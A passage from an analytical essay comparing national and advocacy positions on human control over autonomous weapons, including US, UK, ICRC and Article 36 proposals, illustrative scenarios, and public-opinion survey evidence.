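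Two provisions come close to requiring an override, which may explain the mistake. The first requires every weapon's interface to give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". An operator might satisfy this by setting the functions before launch, and it doesn't require a data link to a weapon in flight. The second is the AI principle called "governable", which the directive applies to AI in weapons. It calls for an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This concerns malfunctions in weapons that use AI, so it doesn't require that a person be able to call off an attack that is proceeding as planned. An automatic shutdown could arguably satisfy it.

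### A ship's missile defense and a loitering munition over a city

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up four antiship missiles 15 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second. The first will hit in about 50 seconds. If an officer had to examine and approve each shot, the crew might stop only one or two of the missiles. The captain has already decided which directions the defenses should cover and what speed and course mark an object as a threat, so the captain switches them to automatic. An officer watches and can stop the firing. The targets are unmanned, the ship is defending itself, and if the surrounding sea and sky are empty, little besides the missiles can match the settings.

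Under the directive, this system is exempt from the senior reviews. It must still pass its tests, and the crew must have appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Most of that judgment comes before the attack, when the captain checks for airliners and friendly aircraft and decides that automatic fire is safe. Requiring a second approval for each missile would cause delay without adding much judgment.

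Now suppose an army sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, over a city for two hours to look for rocket launchers. A launcher may be parked in an empty lot during the first hour and beside a line of people waiting for bread during the second. The commander cannot weigh the harm to those people at launch, because they aren't there yet. The delay between the commander's judgment and the attack, which hardly matters at sea, could make the judgment worthless in a city.

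If the munition selects its own targets, it needs both senior reviews, because it searches for targets rather than defending. The reviewers would have to consider how its design and intended use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The commander could shorten the search to ten minutes, confine it to a closed rail yard, or have an operator approve each target over the link. If the weapon were built to require that approval, with no autonomous mode intended, it would count as semi-autonomous and would no longer need the senior reviews. The directive does not specify which of these options makes human judgment "appropriate", leaving that to the reviewers, the commander and the law of war.

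The contrast is good evidence against applying one rule to both weapons. The Lieber Institute similarly reports the US position that a defensive counter-drone system may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban setting. But it doesn't show that every state must decide for itself. A treaty could require human approval of each target and exempt supervised defenses that fire at incoming missiles. The Pentagon's own directive contains exemptions of this kind, in general terms that another government could copy.

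US officials can answer that exemptions go out of date. The Pentagon added the defense of uncrewed vehicles and some networked defenses to its own list between 2012 and 2023 by rewriting an internal policy, but changing a treaty requires the agreement of other governments, possibly including adversaries. This is a fair reason to keep detailed lists out of a treaty. It is a weaker objection to a short rule about attacks in cities, because the danger there comes from people moving around, and better sensors would only partly remove it.

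### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In March 2026 the US delegation to the GGE rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in its place, according to the Lieber Institute. More than 70 states at that session supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or of context-appropriate human judgment and control.

The American phrase shifts attention from the weapon to the person. Commanders act in "good faith" if they honestly try to apply the law with the information they have. This protects commanders who make reasonable decisions that turn out badly, since in war they often have to act on incomplete information. "Care" also covers their conduct, so an honest officer who never checked anything could still fall short.

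The phrase "good faith" does not address whether the commander could have known enough to judge. A commander might take care over every step of the briefing and sincerely believe that a drone's two-hour search over a city will find only launchers, even though no one present understands the drone's software. The US directive addresses this problem through training, testing and interfaces that operators can understand, so "good faith" is arguably weaker than existing US policy. By September the GGE had agreed, with the US delegation joining the consensus, on wording that included both control and human judgment.

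### Russia, China and India

Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States refused, but reaches a similar result. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the CCW review conference, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". His remarks are in an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions and expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with the law.

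Russia has defended this position with procedural tactics as well as arguments. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites The Guardian, reports that Russian delegates dragged out the November talks to obstruct stricter limits. The United States did not support binding rules there either. Any participating state can block a decision, so a government can keep its freedom to judge for itself without persuading the others.

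China does not claim that existing law is enough. It has supported a ban, but on a very small category. In a working paper for the GGE in 2022, the Chinese government separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gave the unacceptable kind five traits:

- it is lethal;
- it acts without human intervention or control throughout its task;
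- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five traits to count, which is the natural reading, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. A drone that hunts radars without supervision would fall outside the ban because it attacks only radars, and so would any weapon with a working abort switch. In the other half of its proposal, China described acceptable weapons as always under human control and open to suspension by people at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09. It also leaves a gap, since a discriminating weapon that nobody can recall fits neither the banned nor the acceptable category. China's brief statement at the September 2026 meeting supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable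 to everyone.

India's reasons are mostly about timing and security. Its ambassador told the same meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", that the technology is still changing quickly, and that rules should not stigmatize it or hinder legitimate research. India accepted the elements agreed that month as a foundation and asked for enough time to continue deliberating. Unlike Russia's position, India's is compatible with an eventual international standard, although waiting for the technology to settle could delay that standard for a very long time.

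### Whether outsiders can test the standard

Critics object that if each state sets its own standard and applies it in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard has any effect. Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

The American record gives the objection some support. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived the review for those that did, and an outsider could not tell which. The Pentagon became less forthcoming after the 2023 reissue, although the U.S. Department of Defense had promised to be a "transparent global leader" in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09,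 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior official who said that the process had started but that he did not know how much he could say because the matter was classified.

Supporters of the flexible standard reply that other states and courts can still judge an attack under the law of war, whatever internal standard the attacker used. The United States insisted in its 2018 paper that people answer for their decisions to use force "regardless of the nature of the weapon system". Supporters also argue that governments can show one another what they do. At the September meeting, the US delegation proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal duties with these weapons, and called this a transparency measure with value of its own. India asked for a forum in which states would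 discuss how they apply the agreed principles at home.

The third and strongest part of the argument is that compliance with a common rule would be hard to test. A drone that needs an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, since the difference may be a software setting. An inspector who confirmed that there was an approval button would still not know whether operators thought before pressing it, as the American example of reflexive approval illustrates.

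But a common rule would give investigators a standard for judging evidence when it did come out. Suppose they recover a drone's records and find that it searched a city for two hours with no operator connected. If the rule forbade this, they would have found a violation. If states were only required to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment", the drone's owner could still call the search appropriate, and investigators would have to argue about the law of war case by case, probably after people had died. Voluntary exchanges help only as far as governments choose to reveal unflattering facts.

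The United States could answer part of the objection without accepting a treaty by publishing annual counts of the weapons that went through senior review, the weapons officials rejected and the waivers the deputy secretary granted. The 2019 statement gave one such figure, which was zero, and did not describe any weapon.

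## The view that human involvement is spread over a weapon's life and the chain of command

If a ship's captain can exercise most of the necessary judgment by choosing a weapon's settings before the missiles arrive, people may control most weapons in the same way. On this view, the person who fires the weapon matters less than the many people who decided earlier what it could do, where it could go and whom it could attack. The UK government bases its policy on this view. The policy leaves as much room for context as the American standard does, but also describes when people exercise control and who they are.

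### The case for looking at earlier decisions

By the time an operator is ready to fire, little remains to decide. Engineers have determined what the weapon can recognize, testers have found some of the conditions in which it fails, and a commander has chosen where and when to use it. An operator with eight seconds and a blurred image can stop the attack but can't do much to improve it. The commander usually has time to consult a lawyer, and can prevent every mistake the weapon could make in a town by keeping it out of the town.

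People may be unable to supervise a weapon during an attack. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, notes that an enemy may jam the link, the weapon may have to react too quickly for human supervision, or there may be more machines than people can watch. People may then only be able to control the weapon in advance, for example by limiting its area, time and behavior and setting conditions under which it must abort. Boardman and McNeish work for the UK's defense laboratory, but their paper is not government policy. They also cite the researcher Steven Umbrello, who argues that control over design is stricter than control in use, since an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is.

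Some military lawyers reach a similar conclusion. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapons. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* places control in the commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon. It questions whether an operator should have to authorize each attack, because that would give up the speed that makes such weapons attractive.

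The argument from lost communication links is the hardest to answer. Any weapon that waits for an operator's approval needs a rule for what to do when the approval can't reach it, and someone has to write that rule before the attack. Even the strictest real-time control therefore depends partly on earlier decisions.

### The British formula

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Such involvement could be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Like the Pentagon, the ministry gives the example of a ship, whose defenses against hypersonic weapons may have to open fire faster than a person could react.

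The same policy states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This rules out only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, so a drone that hunts radars by itself, within limits an officer has set, could be acceptable.

In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the UK Ministry of Defence would elaborate the phrase so that officers had guidance on particular weapons, in a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Two years later the ministry published detailed instructions in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It has since called the publication the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

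The directive joins the British phrase to the campaigners' one. It bases policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise "through context-appropriate human involvement". Control is the result that the ministry wants, and involvement is the means. A footnote on autonomous systems makes this firmer, stating that there must always be involvement "which achieves meaningful human control" over a system's operation and effects. A project therefore shouldn't be able to comply by adding people who have no influence on what happens. However, the directive defines neither phrase. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, credits the combined wording to the 2022 policy, which actually called for "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".)

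Suppose a British team is developing a drone to find and attack rocket launchers. The directive requires it to assess the context roughly as follows:

1. The team defines the conditions in which the drone's AI has to work, such as terrain, weather and likely interference, and tests it there and at the edges.
2. It analyzes which functions people will perform and which the machine will perform, in every mode, and checks that people remain accountable and in control.
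3. It puts bounds on the drone's behavior, which may be limits of place, time or function.
4. It rates the ethical risk by likelihood and impact. The organization running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, and a central body such as the department's investment committee handles major ones. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers.
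5. For each agreed use, it records where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the use changes, staff must re-examine how people exert control.

Lawyers also review the weapon, as they would any other. Once the drone is in service, its users must monitor its performance and its surroundings, and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

This is much more specific than "appropriate", but it has weaknesses. The risk rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards may underrate the risk and send the project to a lower level for approval. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. It also doesn't list acceptable and unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends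 on how a system does something rather than what it does.

Outsiders can read the questions that British staff must answer, but they can rarely see the answers. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page made with the defense laboratory for project teams, even the directive's risk assessment toolkit was not publicly available.

### The decisions behind one planned strike

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who has studied targeting through exercises, courses and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that human control is already spread out in this way. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she proposed that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces choose and attack targets. She gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that expresses her own views.

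An F-16 is to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot flies within range of the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze the law.

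Ekelhof describes who decides what, and her account gives a fair idea of which decisions could still change if, for instance, displaced families moved into the compound that evening.

| Decision | Who makes it | Could it change before release? |
|---|---|---|
| The compound is a lawful target | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander | Yes, if news of the families reaches headquarters and headquarters can reach the pilot |
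| The expected harm to civilians is acceptable | Planning staff and the commander | Yes, but somebody has to redo the estimate |
| Which bombs to carry | Planning staff | No, once the aircraft has taken off |
| Where the bombs should land | Planning staff; the pilot loads the coordinates | Yes, the pilot can load new coordinates in flight |
| Whether the pilot needs further approval to strike | Higher command | Yes, by radio; when the risk to civilians is low, commanders often let the pilot proceed without asking |
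| When to release | The pilot, on the computer's suggestion | Yes, the pilot can hold the bombs |

After release, the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates.

Most of these decisions can be changed, but only if somebody notices the families. The pilot can't see through the cloud. If no one at headquarters is watching the compound either, nobody in the chain will know of a reason to stop the strike, even though each of them has the power to do so.

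Article 36 does not count pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", as substantive human control. The pilot probably fails that test. Ekelhof thinks the test should instead be whether the military organization as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions, which she calls distributed control. She complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that nobody knew what "meaningful human control" meant, but she thinks it could still mark the threshold of acceptable behavior.

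Her example is good evidence that the last person in the chain does not need to see the target. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the staff in her example had approved one particular compound. When a commander sends out a drone to look for rocket launchers, the approval covers a type of object, and no one has examined the launcher that the drone finds or the street where it is parked.

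### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose dropping the word "control". Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the desired result, and leaves the method to subordinates. Many Western armies say they work this way. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who wanted commanders to write "advance control directives", like the directives in which patients set out their wishes for future medical care.

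Hepworth and colleagues argue that control conflicts with autonomy even when everyone involved is human. A general who delegates an attack to a subordinate can't also direct each movement, or the delegation means nothing. Continuous control of a machine also requires a constant data link, which an enemy can attack, and slows the machine to human speed. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so Hepworth and colleagues would use the same structure for machines and place accountability at the level of the military unit.

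The paper is right that generals do not steer their subordinates. But the conflict it describes between delegation and control depends on a narrow definition of control, as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. British policy counts limits set in advance as control, and on that definition a commander can delegate and still keep control. The Australian doctrine that the paper quotes also describes control as authority over part of what subordinates do, which suggests that a commander who delegates keeps some control.

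Delegating to a person also differs from delegating to a machine because the subordinate has legal duties too. A lieutenant can recognize that an order has become unlawful and refuse it, and can be tried for carrying it out. The paper accepts that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, cannot apply to machines, and proposes replacing it with the commander's confidence in a machine that engineers have tested and certified.

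In the paper's main example, an unmanned vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. Its commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves afterward, and the paper presents the episode as a success for mission command.

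With a dying soldier on board, that is probably the right decision. But if the limit had marked the area in which a drone was allowed to attack, approval afterward would not help anyone the drone had killed outside it. The sensible default for attacks is to stop when contact fails. The Pentagon's directive takes much the same approach to weapons that can't finish an attack within their limits. The example supports letting machines choose routes based on a commander's intent, but not letting them reinterpret limits on the use of force.

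### When the facts change after the decision

As with the loitering munition over a city, an early decision depends on a forecast that becomes less accurate over time. Shortening the mission helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. A family driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 5 kilometers in ten minutes, which could take them from well outside a search area to the middle of it.

Supporters can reply that, besides choosing places where little changes, commanders can keep a link to the weapon so that headquarters can recall it, or program it to abort if it detects people near the target. An automatic abort works only if the sensors can detect people in the conditions of the attack, including people inside buildings.

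Boardman and McNeish add a requirement for designers, drawn from the work of a NATO research group. The system should give trained people the information to understand the "likely future situation" in which it will act without supervision. This is the right requirement, but the understanding only has to be "[sufficiently accurate]", with brackets in the original because each project must supply its own measure. The draft therefore leaves open the main point in dispute, which is how accurate a forecast has to be before someone may rely on it to kill people.

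The two scientists acknowledge that rapidly reassessing human control during an operation is an unsolved problem, one that will be "challenging, but necessary if control is to be maintained". The UK Ministry of Defence similarly requires users to monitor a system's surroundings at a "contextually appropriate rate". That might mean once an hour for a compound in the desert but every few seconds for a drone circling over a crowded city, which would turn control in advance back into real-time supervision.

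### Whether anyone judges the whole attack

Spreading decisions over many people can also mean that each person considers only part of an attack. Ekelhof notes that when staff develop and approve a target, they have not yet considered which weapon to use. Others choose the weapon and estimate the harm, and the pilot relies on all of them. But to judge proportionality, somebody has to consider the target, the weapon and the surroundings together.

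Involving more people does not automatically make an attack safer. Suppose five people each make one decision, each is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If nobody checks the others' work, all five decisions will be right only about 77 percent of the time. Spreading decisions across several people protects civilians if those who act later can catch earlier mistakes, which takes time, information and a willingness to question a superior's conclusion. Software can make this harder, because an officer who receives a ranked list of buildings may not know what the engineers or analysts assumed when they produced it.

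Critics add that describing current practice can turn into defending it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems, argues that practice with such systems has made a smaller role for operators seem acceptable and "appropriate" without governments ever openly saying so. It looks most closely at four systems involved in failures, so it can't show how often failures happen. But it does raise a fair question about whether the small role of Ekelhof's pilot is good enough, even if it is normal in modern air forces.

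The British directive partly addresses this by requiring staff to record who is ultimately responsible for each use of a system, but that person can be responsible for an attack without having examined it. The directive also recommends, but does not require, that an expert make additional checks on the output of AI that supports important or risky decisions.

The Map of Practices from the AutoPractices project at the University of Southern Denmark offers a better test, based on the three capacities to understand, decide in time and act. In the planned strike, the pilot can act until the last moment but understands little about the compound. The commander understood the compound and had time to think when approving the target, but can act on new information only while the radio works. Together they have all three capacities as long as they stay in contact and someone is still watching the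 target.

One more signature would add only the nominal approval that the project's experts warned against. An armed force could meet the test by requiring that one person see the whole case for the attack and remain able to stop it for as long as it can be stopped. This rule would be compatible with distributed control, because everyone else in the chain would keep doing the same work. But it would also come close to the demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting that demand at the center of the debate.

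## The view that meaningful human control should be required by law

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accept that many people shape an attack before anyone launches a weapon, but they want the law to guarantee that somebody still judges each attack. In their view, the law of war is based on the assumption that a person will consider a particular target at a particular time and decide whether attacking it is lawful. A weapon that searches for its own targets can keep attacking long after that person's knowledge is out of date, and no existing rule specifies a time limit. If each government sets its own limit, competition with rivals will lead governments to loosen their limits. Supporters therefore conclude that all governments must be bound by the same limit.

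Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that want a legally binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of armed conflict and promotes the law that governs it, also wants one.

### Where the phrase came from

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorize an attack. The ministry thought that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and that it would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. At the time, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

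Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the assurance meant little, because somebody always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission. The organization asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least these requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon there.
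- **Action:** a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

What the requirement covers depends heavily on the words "individual attacks". Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, so a captain who switches on a ship's defenses against a salvo of missiles could probably meet the standard. But it held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely assessment. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that the phrase was spreading without those two words, so it could also mean control over a weapon system or its critical functions. The British directive of 2024, for example, applies the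 phrase to a system's operation and effects.

Article 36 (2016) later set out the legal reasoning. Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Because this duty applies to each attack, its protection depends on how large an "attack" can be. A general who approved a week of autonomous strikes across a province as a single attack would make one legal judgment where the law now calls for hundreds. Article 36 doubted that national legal reviews could prevent this, since the reviewers would be applying the same expanded concept of an attack.

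It also conceded that existing law doesn't identify the point at which a single judgment covers too much. One judgment may reasonably cover a group of tanks in a small area that the commander knows well. As the tanks spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, and the judgment eventually becomes unreasonable. This concession is the best reason for a new rule and a fair answer to the American claim that existing law is comprehensive.

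### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control consists of. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. In their version, the process can include machines and must meet two conditions.

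Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition tracking. The people and machines that together produce the attack must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test is whether the attack would still have gone ahead if the facts had been different, for example if children had been near the target. A record of good results is not enough. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow behind the wolves and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

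The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame him or her for those effects. The same person must understand both. If the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

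A sensor-fused artillery shell can pass both the tracking and tracing tests. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains that the shell's sensors search a preset area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. Suppose gunners fire one at an open field where a scout can see six tanks and nothing else. The shell alone would fail the tracking test, because it responds to heat and might hit a tractor or a school bus. But the scout and the commander are part of the system too. If the scout had reported a bus, the commander would have held fire, and the shell's short flight leaves little time for a bus to arrive. The attack also passes the tracing test if the commander has learned what else can set off the sensor and accepts the blame for a mistake. The same attack on a busy road would not pass both tests.

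The Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, may fail the tracking test. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel's report that in Libya in 2020 such weapons hunted retreating fighters and could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The passage does not establish that any drone chose a person to attack by itself. If one did, by recognizing human shapes, it would have attacked a surrendering or badly wounded fighter like any other, even though its commander would have had a reason, and a legal duty, to spare that fighter. With no data link, nobody could have stopped it. The drone would then fail the test however well the commander understood it.

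Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for less than some campaigners. They don't think an operator must decide shortly before each attack, and they accept that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control. They also think Roorda, who would rely on NATO's targeting procedures, assumes too easily that commanders will understand what they are launching. Their conditions for meaningful human control explain well why a weapon can be acceptable in one place and not in another, but they would work poorly as a treaty article because governments would still have to agree on whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them.

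### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC proposes rules that a commander could follow without a theory of responsibility. It starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits a general "target profile", so the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target.

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that apply force to people. It recommended a combination of limits for all other autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021). These limits can be applied to the examples of the ship and the city drone from the discussion of the American view.

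| Limit | What the ICRC recommends | Ship's missile defense on an empty sea | Drone hunting rocket launchers over a city for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | For example, only objects that are military by nature | Meets it | Meets it, if it attacks only launchers |
| Duration, area and scale | Tight enough for people to judge and control a specific attack | Meets it | Probably fails |
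| Situation | For example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Meets it | Fails |
| Human role | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Meets it, since an officer can stop the firing | Meets it only while somebody watches over a working link |

This proposal lets a ship fire automatically, so it avoids the strongest American objection to a fixed rule, which was that it would leave ships defenseless against a salvo. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. The ICRC's limits would write much of that practice into law before armies abandon it.

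The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) defends two provisions that were missing from the draft then before the group. One, which had appeared in earlier drafts, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while an army uses them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by noon, and a weapon with the bus in its target profile could strike it at either time. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object.

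The other provision would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC thinks such weapons would create a serious risk of unlawful killing in almost any realistic battle, because wounded or surrendering soldiers still look like soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

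These provisions would prevent armies from using autonomous weapons in some situations where they would be useful. An army fighting a militia that travels in ordinary pickup trucks could make little use of them, because the trucks are not military by nature. A garrison that expected infantry to attack at night, when its own radio links might be jammed, could not leave a gun to fire at the attackers by itself. The ICRC would presumably answer that people can still fire at the militia and the infantry, and that a machine is most likely to kill the wrong person in these cases.

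The line between people and objects is also awkward, since a weapon that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. In its 2018 ethics report, quoted in the notes to its position, the ICRC said that ethical concerns might limit even attacks on objects, depending on the danger to human life.

### What the campaigners want beyond this

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch agree with most of the ICRC's scheme, and Stop Killer Robots, like the ICRC, wants a ban on anti-personnel systems. They differ from the ICRC in relying more on human control to define which weapons should be banned. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, so banning these weapons amounts to requiring such control. The ICRC instead defines its proposed bans by particular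 features and uses, and would ban an anti-personnel weapon regardless of how much control its user had.

Stop Killer Robots fears that diplomats' focus on compliance with existing law has pushed aside "the broader importance of meaningful human control in the use of force". If lawyers became satisfied that a machine complied with the laws of war, most of the ICRC's legal reasons for restricting it would no longer apply, but Stop Killer Robots would still object to it.

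The campaigners were also more impatient. Just before the November 2026 review conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They warned of algorithmic bias and violations of human rights law as well as unlawful attacks in war. Stop Killer Robots had already urged willing states to negotiate elsewhere if others blocked progress, whereas the ICRC directed its August proposals to the CCW. The conference instead extended the expert group's work by two years.

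### If machines became more accurate than soldiers

If, in ten years, a drone could tell fighters from civilians better than the average infantryman can, some of the arguments for human control would no longer hold, but fewer than one might expect.

The argument from legal compliance has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that machines can't distinguish civilians or judge proportionality well enough. This depends on the technology, and if drones became good enough at both, the same reasoning would favor using them. Article 36's form is stronger because it is "not dependent upon claims regarding the technical capacity" of future weapons. The law places its duties on people, so people have to make these judgments however good the machine is.

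A critic may ask why humans should keep making a judgment if doing so leads to more deaths. Article 36 replies that judgments about small areas and short periods protect civilians better than broad ones do, and that broadening the concept of an attack would weaken the law as a whole. This prediction is plausible, but good enough evidence about the drones could disprove it.

The argument from accountability would still apply to accurate weapons, though in fewer cases. An accurate drone would kill fewer people by mistake, but each mistake might be harder to blame on anyone, because a commander can reasonably trust a weapon that is almost never wrong. The law might still hold someone to account. If it could not, a state might at least pay compensation, which would help the families without identifying anyone at fault.

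The argument from dignity would still hold, because it concerns how people die rather than how many. Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". When a machine kills someone because sensor data fit a profile, nobody has considered whether to kill that person or had the chance to hesitate. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) described the concern as replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensors, software and machine processes". Some hold that this is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name the Holy See among them.

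Militaries already kill many people whom no one has considered individually. Gunners shell positions they never see, and the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example bombs a compound through cloud. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone still decided to attack those soldiers at that place and time. This is a real difference, but a small one when the gunner has only a set of coordinates. The argument also gives little reason to restrict a weapon that shoots down missiles, so it supports a ban on anti-personnel weapons much better than it supports a general rule on control.

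How much weight dignity should have also depends on how much more accurate drones are than humans. A government could defend leaving the decision to humans if drones made only slightly fewer mistakes. But if using drones would halve civilian deaths, it would be very hard to explain to the families of those who would have lived why the manner of a soldier's death mattered more.

### Public conscience and the nine-country survey

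Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to public opinion, and there is some basis for this in the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the advocacy group Article 36 cited a survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. It found that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40 percent strongly, and that opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

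Newer and broader evidence is more mixed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images, through identifying targets for air strikes, to a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

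The defense system had the least support in every country, and support fell most sharply for uses that combined lethal force with the absence of a human. This fits the campaigners' beliefs about public unease. But the system's average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, and people in the other eight countries did not, on average, reject it. (The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 at one point.)

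The survey also measured moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. This opposition had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together (standardized coefficient −0.02). It was more strongly linked to lower support for the autonomous defense system considered alone (−0.17), but belief in the general benefits of AI predicted support for that system about four times as strongly. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival countries to adopt it.

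The question described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units" and did not mention civilians. More respondents would probably have opposed a drone that hunts individual people. The sample also omitted Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had more direct experience of war.

A poll can show whether a treaty would have public support, but even a very lopsided result could not show that a weapon is unlawful or that it kills more civilians than a soldier would. The protocol gives no method for determining what the public conscience dictates, and a poll in nine countries is a weak basis for a rule that binds everyone. On this evidence, a ban on machines that kill without human involvement would start with more public sympathy than a general restriction on military AI, but governments that refused it might not face much outrage.

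### Whether "meaningful" is any clearer than "appropriate"

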